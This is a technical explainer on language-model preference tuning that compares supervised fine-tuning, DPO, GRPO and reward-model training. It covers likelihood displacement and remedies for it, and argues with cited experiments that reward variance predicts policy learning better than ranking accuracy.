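In the three-answer example, the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3. Supervised fine-tuning on C gives a step of (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) on the three logits. This lowers A's logit more than B's because A is more probable, even though A has a higher reward. The reward-model update is (−0.05, −0.33, 0.38), which reflects all three scores. DPO on the pair "C over B", with $\beta = 0.1$, gives a first step of (0, −0.05, 0.05). The pair does not include A, and the two terms for A's logit cancel.

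GRPO with two answers per prompt has the same form as DPO, with weights of +1 and −1. But under GRPO, the policy has just generated both answers, and the weights stay at ±1 as long as the scores differ.

Supervised fine-tuning never marks an answer as bad, and adding answers marked as bad does not always change the expected update. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a version of SPIN, a method that treats the example answer as preferred and the policy's own sample as rejected. If every pair has the same weight, the expected update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning, because pushing down all of the policy's own samples equally averages to zero. This is also why subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. Negative updates on the policy's own samples change the expected update only when their weights depend on the answer,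 and a reward model can supply such weights.

### Deriving DPO from the ideal policy

DPO starts from the ideal policy for the KL-regularised objective, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ therefore depends only on how the ideal policy and the reference model rate the two answers. DPO puts the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible:

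$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, as the score. Both answers are fixed text, so backpropagation runs from the loss to the weights with no sampling step in between. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable than reinforcement learning.

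The formula holds for the three answers. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 24%, 5% and 71%. The log-ratios of these probabilities to the reference probabilities are −0.74, −1.74 and 1.26. C's log-ratio is 2 higher than A's, and A's is 1 higher than B's, which matches the differences between their scores.

The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

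The sigmoid is the weight $w$ from before, the probability of the wrong outcome under the implicit rewards. It starts at 0.5, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. It falls as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, but slowly when $\beta$ is small. Reducing $w$ to 0.05 requires a gap of about 30 nats with $\beta = 0.1$, and about 300 with $\beta = 0.01$. A pair that the policy confidently ranks in the wrong order has a weight close to 1, so a mislabelled pair can keep having a large effect on the update.

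### A falling loss and a less likely preferred answer

The weight and the loss both depend on the gap between the log-ratios, not on whether the preferred answer has become more likely. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has reached one of the following states.

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +5 | −5 | 0.313 |
| −2 | −12 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the argument of the sigmoid is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1, and −log σ(1) is 0.313. The loss has more than halved and the policy ranks the pair correctly, yet the preferred answer is about 7 times less likely than before training ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), and the rejected answer is about 160,000 times less likely. The lost probability has moved to other answers, for which the loss has no term, an effect called likelihood displacement.

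Displacement can be correct. The ideal policy in the three-answer example lowers A from 50% to 24%, even though A beats B, because C is better than both. If both answers in a pair are mediocre, a good policy should produce both less often. But DPO has no way to check where the lost probability goes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that this probability can move to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less safe.

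### Why the preferred answer falls

If every answer had its own logit, one pair could not cause displacement. Training on the pair "C over B" would raise C's logit and lower B's by the same amount, which always makes C more likely. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one gradient step on a single pair also made the preferred answer more likely in a language model. The rejected answer became less likely and unrelated answers hardly changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset of pairs, many preferred answers lost probability.

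A model uses the same weights for every answer and processes two similar answers in similar ways, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. *Unintentional Unalignment* measures this similarity with the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity), which compares the model's internal representations of the two answers in a pair. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. If both answers are refusals with slightly different wording, for example, lowering the probability of one can make the model less likely to refuse in general.

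The softmax adds a second effect, known as squeezing. Suppose A, B and C are possible next tokens with probabilities 0.79, 0.01 and 0.20, and training pushes down only B. A step of size 1 against the gradient of B's log-probability changes the logits by +0.79, −0.99 and +0.20. A's probability rises to 0.88, while C's falls to 0.12. B's probability could fall by at most 0.01, so most of A's gain came from C, which training did not target. In a DPO pair, the positive update would cancel this effect if it acted on the same next-token distribution. But once the two answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so the cancellation is only partial.

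Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured squeezing in Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 nats on average and that of rejected answers by 26.4, while the model's most likely outputs gained 5.9. The effect varied widely between models. On the same data, preferred answers lost 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on another dataset LLaMA-7B's preferred answers gained 1.1.

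Other explanations start from the loss. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) conclude that the rejected answer dominates training, because the same change in probability moves the logarithm more when the probability is small. If the preferred answer starts at 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1, cutting the rejected answer to 0.05 widens the gap in log probability as much as doubling the preferred one to 0.8. Their conclusion is too strong, because gradient descent changes logits, and the slope of a softmax probability is proportional to the probability, which cancels most of the imbalance. The argument does show that the loss can reach its minimum without the preferred answer becoming more probable.

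In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a defective objective, whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. A KL divergence cannot be negative when summed over all answers, but a sum over only some of them can be, and each term $\pi_\theta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is lowest when the policy's probability is $1/e$, or 37%, of the reference model's. The defective objective therefore rewards lowering the probabilities of the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset scores at least as high, every optimal policy for that objective cuts both answers in the pair to 37% of their original probability or less. The result concerns optimal policies, and Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover how an optimiser reaches them.

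They also tracked individual answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs (passes through the data), using LoRA and $\beta = 0.01$. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a general set of AI-labelled comparisons, the figure was only 35.57%. The small $\beta$ may partly explain why the fall persisted, since at 0.01 the weight on a pair hardly shrinks until the log-ratios are very far apart. Four epochs is also a long run for DPO, and by then the model's summaries were clearly worse than before DPO.

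### Negative updates in GRPO

GRPO also lowers the probability of some answers, and because all answers share the same weights, this can hold back the correct ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of a set of maths questions, took a single GRPO step from the original weights, and measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed. For many questions it barely rose, and for some it fell, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the negative updates, it usually rose much more, including several times as much for many of the questions where it had risen least under GRPO.

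The weakest gains came on questions with wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly, then dropped 29 from the final set and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO gave every token in that answer the same negative weight, including the correct list, which also appeared in the right answers. The weight can be large on easy questions, where the only wrong answer among eight gets an advantage of −2.65.

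Training only on correct answers did worse than also penalising wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 on five maths benchmarks without the penalty and 41.1 with it. Deng and colleagues removed or reduced the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that most resembled parts of the correct ones. This raised the average to 41.9, and in a 3-billion-parameter model from 33.9 to 36.3. The second gain is less solid than it looks because it comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC, where the score rose from 35.0 to 47.5. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5, so the difference is probably five problems out of 40.

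GRPO also has a safeguard that DPO lacks. If training shifts probability to a bad answer, the policy will start to generate it, and the reward model or answer checker can then give it a low score. DPO's pairs stay the same even when the policy's outputs change.

### Remedies for displacement

The simplest remedy is to add a supervised loss on the preferred answer, with a coefficient $\alpha$. Cho and colleagues note that this term dominates at the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$. At the start of training, the preferred answer has a weight of 1.05 and the rejected one a weight of −0.05, so the method is close to plain supervised fine-tuning. In a deliberately extreme test that repeated 1% of the data for 100 epochs, the method raised the preferred answers' probability toward 1 and moved the model far from the reference model.

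Bounded-DPO limits how much the policy can reduce its loss by suppressing the rejected answer. It replaces that answer's probability in the loss with the average of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. This average cannot fall below half of the reference value, so suppression can widen the gap between the two answers in the loss by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, that lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659, and any further reduction must come from the preferred answer. In the paper that introduced it, Bounded-DPO did best with both model sizes on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

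| Training of Qwen2.5 | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.0 | Not given |
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| DPOP, which penalises a fall in the preferred answer | 26.5 | 72.5 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once on 541 instructions, so differences of about a point could be noise. Ordinary DPO still did better than supervised fine-tuning alone.

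Mouiche and Bahi reduce the update on a rejected answer once it has become very unlikely, because lowering its probability further does little except cause squeezing. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor that falls toward zero as the answer's average token probability drops below about 10%. They compared it with several alternatives on Pythia-410M. IPO and Cal-DPO aim for a fixed target instead of an ever wider gap, DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term equally for all pairs, and extended supervised fine-tuning trains on both answers before DPO begins.

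| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Change in preferred | Change in unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

All figures are in nats. DPO and DPO-Shift have the widest gaps, but they also lowered the log-probability of unrelated answers the most and that of preferred answers by more than 10 nats. The gap, which many dashboards call the reward margin, is therefore a poor basis for choosing among these methods. Cal-DPO does nearly as well as Gate-DPO without a gate. There is little evidence that the answers themselves improved. AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of cases, but on only 30 prompts.

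SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, replaces the KL divergence with a measure that doesn't encourage lowering the probability of answers in the dataset. In effect, each answer gets its own $\beta$, which grows as the answer becomes less likely. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 4.21% kept falling throughout training with SquaredPO, compared with 99.63% with DPO. After four epochs, GPT-4 preferred SquaredPO's summaries to the untrained model's 51.0% of the time, and DPO's 34.7% of the time.

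SquaredPO prevented the damage, but with a win rate of 51.0%, it hardly improved the model. Its loss may explain why. With $\beta = 0.01$ and the preferred answer's probability unchanged, SquaredPO's push practically vanishes once the rejected answer's log-ratio reaches −6, whereas DPO's weight is still at 97% of its starting value. SquaredPO may therefore have avoided displacement partly by stopping early. One epoch of DPO did about as well, with a win rate of 51.8%.

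Developers can also change the data. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports that removing the pairs with the highest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the loss of refusals. This shrinks the dataset but needs no new loss function, and it seems a sensible first step when a dataset contains many near-duplicates. Whichever remedy a team uses, it should plot the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately, because displacement isn't visible in the difference between them.

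### Why a reward model should lose information

A reward model summarises human comparisons, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about what people prefer. New answers from the policy don't add any either, because the reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons. This raises the question of why developers should train a reward model at all.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy against it gives the same policy as DPO. The reward model must be able to express exactly the same set of reward functions as the policy's implicit reward, the language model must be able to represent the ideal policies, and both kinds of training must find their exact optimum. The result then holds however few comparisons there are and whatever answers they cover.

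Their experiments did not match the theorem. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint and using the same human comparisons. They used DPO's loss throughout to rule out differences between optimisers. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. With the same settings and number of gradient steps, online training had a higher win rate than offline training when GPT-4o judged the summaries. The difference stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when they reduced the number of human comparisons. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished DPO on the same comparisons.

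Swamy and colleagues tested several possible reasons.

- Fresh answers might have value in themselves, as earlier work concluded. The team objects that this gives no mechanism, since the labels on those answers contain no new human judgements.
- Offline training might fail to keep the policy near the reference model. Both versions used the same regulariser, though, and the gap remained.
- Extra pairs might make the optimisation easier even when they add no information. Nearly tripling the number of online training pairs, by adding new prompts, barely changed the results.
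- Reward models might make better use of varied data. The online round still helped when every summary in the data came from a single model.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation doesn't account for.

They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a network needs fewer comparisons to learn to judge summaries well than to learn to write them well. Optimising against the resulting reward model then limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

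If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage over DPO when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. With summaries of only two words, online training improved on DPO by about 1 percentage point at most. With ROUGE-L as the reward, which roughly counts the words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary, online training gave no improvement.

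Both results fit the prediction but could have other explanations. A two-word summary may leave little room for improvement. The reward model in the ROUGE-L test was not given the human summary, so it could only estimate the true score. A policy gains little from an inaccurate reward model, whatever causes the inaccuracy. Fresh answers can still help, even though the data processing inequality limits how much information about human preferences a policy can contain. An offline run may not extract all of that information, and labelled samples from the current policy can correct specific mistakes that the original pairs never covered.

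Kim and colleagues point out that a policy can minimise the DPO loss by matching the ideal policy's relative probabilities on the answers in the dataset while behaving arbitrarily on all others. If the dataset contains no examples of some bad habit, DPO gives no direct signal against it. They therefore recommend repeated rounds in which the improved policy writes new answers for comparison.

### The policy as its own reward model

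DPO's implicit reward can rank answers, so a DPO-trained policy and its reference model together form a kind of reward model. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well such a policy would generalise compared with an explicit reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward using the same starting models, data and loss. The only difference was whether the reward came from an extra output layer or from the log-probability of the answer.

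"Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?" challenges the idea that an implicit reward model ranks poorly because it has to learn to write as well as judge. The paper tests this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checching such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. Pythia-1B, trained as an implicit reward model, could not write a single correct route, yet it told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly better than the explicit version's 98.0%.

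A policy can rank answers correctly yet rarely write the correct ones, because its implicit reward depends on how much more likely an answer has become, not on how likely it is. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring correct answers 1 point higher than incorrect ones never requires making them more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. If the reference model would write a correct answer once in a trillion tries, the trained policy could rank answers perfectly and still write it only once in about 45 million.

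Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models depend too heavily on exact wording. Training an explicit reward model mostly changes how it scores internal representations, which are similar for answers with similar meanings. Training an implicit one raises the probability of particular tokens, which may not make a paraphrase more likely and may even make it less likely. In tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit versions were usually less accurate than the explicit ones when another model had paraphrased or translated the answers. The implicit versions did as well or better on maths and code, which were absent from the training data.

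The Hamiltonian result shows that learning to judge does not require learning to write. Swamy and colleagues could still be right about summaries, since their claim concerns how many examples each skill takes. But dependence on wording could also explain some of their findings. It would make DPO's implicit reward less accurate than an explicit one on ordinary summaries, but give the explicit model little advantage under ROUGE-L, where the exact words matter. An experiment that varied the difficulty of writing while keeping the role of wording fixed would help separate the two explanations.

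### When to use each method

Supervised fine-tuning is the best choice when someone can supply a good answer and the policy almost never writes one, because the reward-model update then has almost nothing to reinforce. But supervised fine-tuning can't directly use the information that an answer is bad, and it trains the policy to imitate an example's weaknesses along with its strengths.

DPO suits teams that have reliable pairs and limited computing power and do not want to generate text during training. It works best when the answers in each pair differ clearly and come from a model close to the one being trained, and when the run is short. Rafailov and colleagues reported that it matched or beat PPO-based methods with almost no tuning. Swamy and colleagues cite comparisons from universities, industry and open-source developers in which online methods performed better, and they found the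 same after carefully tuning their own DPO baseline. So the early result does not justify choosing DPO for quality when a team has the resources to use an online method.

A reward model is worth the extra effort when it scores the policy's current answers accurately, which is most likely when good answers are long and hard to write but easy to recognise. It can also label new answers indefinitely without more human work. The drawback is that the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. DPO is only partly safer, because it can also over-optimise its implicit reward.

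A team can use a reward model without using policy gradients. In their online runs, Swamy and colleagues used the reward model only to pick a best and a worst answer, then applied DPO's loss to that pair. Their results support scoring the policy's own answers with a separate model, but they don't show that PPO or GRPO would use those scores better than online DPO. A team that already has a working DPO pipeline can add the ranking step before trying either.

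## Choosing a reward model the policy can learn from

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model puts in the right order. This measure suits methods that use only the order, such as picking the best and worst of several answers for online DPO. PPO and RLOO also use how far apart the scores are, and any policy gradient depends on which answers the policy writes. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore train the same policy at very different speeds.

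### Same ranking, different update

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.52. Both rank C first, A second and B last, so they are equally accurate.

| | Scores 1, 0, 3 | Scores 0.51, 0.50, 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.1 | 0.509 |
| Reward variance | 1.09 | 0.000049 |
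| Gradient on the logits | (−0.05, −0.33, 0.38) | (0.0005, −0.0027, 0.0022) |

The largest entry falls from 0.38 to 0.0027. If the true qualities are also 1, 0 and 3, a small step with the squeezed scores raises true quality by about 1/150 as much.

Reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the prompt's mean score, with each answer weighted by its probability under the policy, so it depends on both the reward model and the policy. If a reward model shrinks the differences between scores by the same factor for every prompt, developers can multiply the scores back up. It is harder to correct a reward model that shrinks these differences much more for some prompts than for others, or one whose remaining differences are smaller than its errors.

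### A good answer that the policy rarely writes

The best answer can get almost no reinforcement even when the reward variance is reasonably large. Suppose the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and the scores are again 1, 0 and 3. The variance is 0.25. The gradient for each answer's logit is the answer's advantage times its probability, which gives 0.238 for A, −0.241 for B and 0.0024 for C. After a step of size 1, C's probability falls from 0.100% to 0.093% because A's logit rises so much more. With sampled answers, most updates don't involve C at all, since a group of eight misses it 99.2% of the time.

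Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a mediocre answer like A can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. The policy first concentrates on A. Once it writes almost nothing else, the reward variance is close to zero and the gradient nearly disappears. With exact gradients and steps of size 1, C needs about 10,000 steps to reach a probability of 50%. If the reward model wrongly scored A at 0, the same as B, C would need only about 220 steps, even though the starting variance would be just 0.009.

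Other errors make little difference. If an answer's wrong score is below the policy's average, training seldom makes that answer more likely. A wrong score on an answer the policy almost never writes barely affects the early updates, but this guarantee weakens exponentially with training time because a rare answer can become common.

The stalling proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that share no features. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre answer need not keep the policy from reaching the best one when the two are similar. They also tested the idea on the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts that imposed two constraints on the answer. In some cases where one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy learned only that one when each constraint earned half credit, but learned both when only full success was rewarded. In other cases, half credit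 worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### The vanishing-gradient theorem

The general result about low variance comes from Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For scores between −1 and 1, they proved that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\big\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3},$$

where $V(x)$ is the expected score on prompt $x$, $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the scores over the policy's answers, $L$ is the answer length in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the policy's weights can affect its logits. The expected score itself does not appear on the right. A policy whose answers are all equally bad therefore gets as little gradient as one whose answers are all equally good.

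The gradient is the average of the advantage times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$. For a softmax policy, that vector is never longer than $\sqrt{2}L\gamma$, and the average size of the advantage is at most $\sigma$. The gradient's length is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}L\gamma\sigma$. This limit is tighter than the published one, and supervised fine-tuning has no such limit.

PPO has the same problem, because its first step on each batch follows the same gradient. Adam, the optimiser most runs use, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with widely spread scores still dominate it. Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets with two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had poor average scores with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature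 and adding a bonus for varied output didn't fix this adequately. A short round of supervised fine-tuning first worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned the result into a lower bound on training time. To raise the expected reward on a prompt by a chosen amount, training needs a time of at least

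$$t \;\ge\; \frac{c}{L^2 J^2}\,\Big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

Here $J$ is the largest value that $\gamma$ takes during the run, and $c$ depends on the chosen gain and the KL coefficient. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 8 doubles the bound, and cutting it by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly. The bound covers gains in true quality as well as in the score, with or without a KL penalty.

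The bound is too loose to predict the length of a run, since $L^2$ alone is about 260,000 for answers of 512 tokens. It also sets only a minimum length, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. *MMR1* (2025) proves a bound in the other direction, showing that the expected improvement in the reward model's score from a REINFORCE step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But that score may not reflect true quality.

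Neither bound depends on accuracy. Suppose a third reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 0.1 and 3. It ranks A and B wrongly, so its accuracy is 67%. With the original probabilities, it still raises true quality about 145 times faster at first than the perfectly accurate scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.52. Razin and colleagues give a more extreme example. Their perfectly accurate reward model puts all answers in the right order but scores them within a very narrow range, which can make training arbitrarily slow. Their inaccurate one scores a single good answer far above the rest and ranks nearly all other pairs wrongly, but the training time is at most roughly one over the good answer's starting probability.

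The best reward model also depends on the policy. Two reward models might each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often writes only one of those answers will learn quickly from the reward model that scores it highly and get almost no signal from the other. A more ordinary example would be a reward model that scores fluent writing above clumsy writing but scores all fluent answers alike, which could improve a weak policy a good deal but barely change one that already writes fluently.

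### What the experiments found

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B with prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a proxy for true quality. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many prompts had answers from the policy. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by a thousand on half the prompts, which preserved the ranking of answers to each prompt. They trained the policy with RLOO, using two answers per prompt.

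To compare the reward models fairly, the team sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 answers. Each model's total variance is then 1, so the reward variance below is roughly the share of variation between answers to the same prompt. The rest is variation between prompts, which the baseline removes.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
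|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, because the policy was in effect learning from only half the prompts.

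In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy even outperformed training on ArmoRM directly, although ArmoRM was also the measure of success. Later, the proxies levelled off sooner, and true quality could fall. The variances suggest that the first proxy started faster because it pushed the policy harder, not because it measured quality better. About 63% of its variation lay within prompts, against 26% of ArmoRM's, so after normalisation its typical gap between two answers was about 1.6 times as wide. With the same KL coefficient, that amounts to a KL penalty 1.6 times weaker. The accurate reward models also typically reached a given quality with less drift from the starting policy.

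Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the trained score after one epoch, and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. The correlation with true quality was weaker in the other settings.

| Correlation with the gain in true quality | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and overall accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
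| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different stand-in for true quality | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Each correlation is based on six reward models, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the correlations for accuracy are weak evidence about ordinary reward models. The combined measure was the best predictor in every setting.

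The team also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, and the gain in true quality for three small policies trained with it.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by the team | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
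| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The best reward model sometimes depends on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the best results for one version of Llama and the worst for the other. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was the least accurate on their answers, and much of that gain was not matched by a gain in true quality. With policies of about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which also had the highest RewardBench score, came first for all three, though for one of them the lead was within the noise.

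### How far the theory carries over

The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. The claims about accuracy and about different policies also assume a tabular policy, in which every answer has its own logit. In a real network, learning from one prompt can help with another, and the Jacobian in the time bound could grow during training and offset the effect of low variance. The experiments used ordinary networks and sampled gradients, and their results broadly agreed with the theory, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on these assumptions.

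GRPO seems to be an easy fix because it divides each prompt's advantages by their standard deviation. For large groups, the expected gradient is about (0.07, −0.39, 0.31) with the squeezed scores and (−0.05, −0.32, 0.36) with the original ones. The division would therefore largely repair the squeezed version of ArmoRM, whose small score differences are still accurate. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the public reward models, so they did not test this case.

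But a real reward model's small score differences contain errors, and the division magnifies those too. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same drawback, and it didn't change the trends when Razin's team tried it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model, with and without GRPO's division. Removing the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing test. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, removing it made little difference. They trained only one model per setting and relied on an AI judge, but both results fit the noise explanation, which is that with a learned reward model, the division restores the size of the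 update but not the information in it.

Prompts with low reward variance do harm in another way when a run has a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, sorted the prompts for agents on multi-step tasks into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the reward grew with variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat, so those terms dominated the update on the lowest-variance prompts. Training only on the higher-variance prompts improved performance. These weren't preference-tuning runs, and with a learned reward model, high variance can also mean large errors.

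### What accuracy benchmarks predict

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, includes PPO results for eight strong reward models that were well matched to the policy. The reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the resulting policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

Shang and colleagues tried to improve on accuracy by ignoring ranking errors in which every worse answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true quality better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the training prompts.

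For reward models that write a rationale before their verdict, it may help to check the rationale too. *R-Align* (2026) found that verdict accuracy only weakly predicted the trained policy's performance. A measure that also included rationale quality had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy's performance on one benchmark.

### Checks to make before training

The most useful data are the policy's own answers to the prompts it will train on. A team can take the checkpoint that training will start from, sample about ten answers to each of 500 prompts at the training temperature, and score them with every candidate reward model. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all the answers, as Razin's team did, makes the within-prompt variances comparable across models. There is no established threshold. In their experiments, the variances for learned reward models ranged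 from about 0.25 to 0.75, with the lowest values for policies that had already been instruction-tuned. A team should also plot the variance for each prompt, because a reward model can have a reasonable average variance even if it scores all the answers almost the same on half of the prompts.

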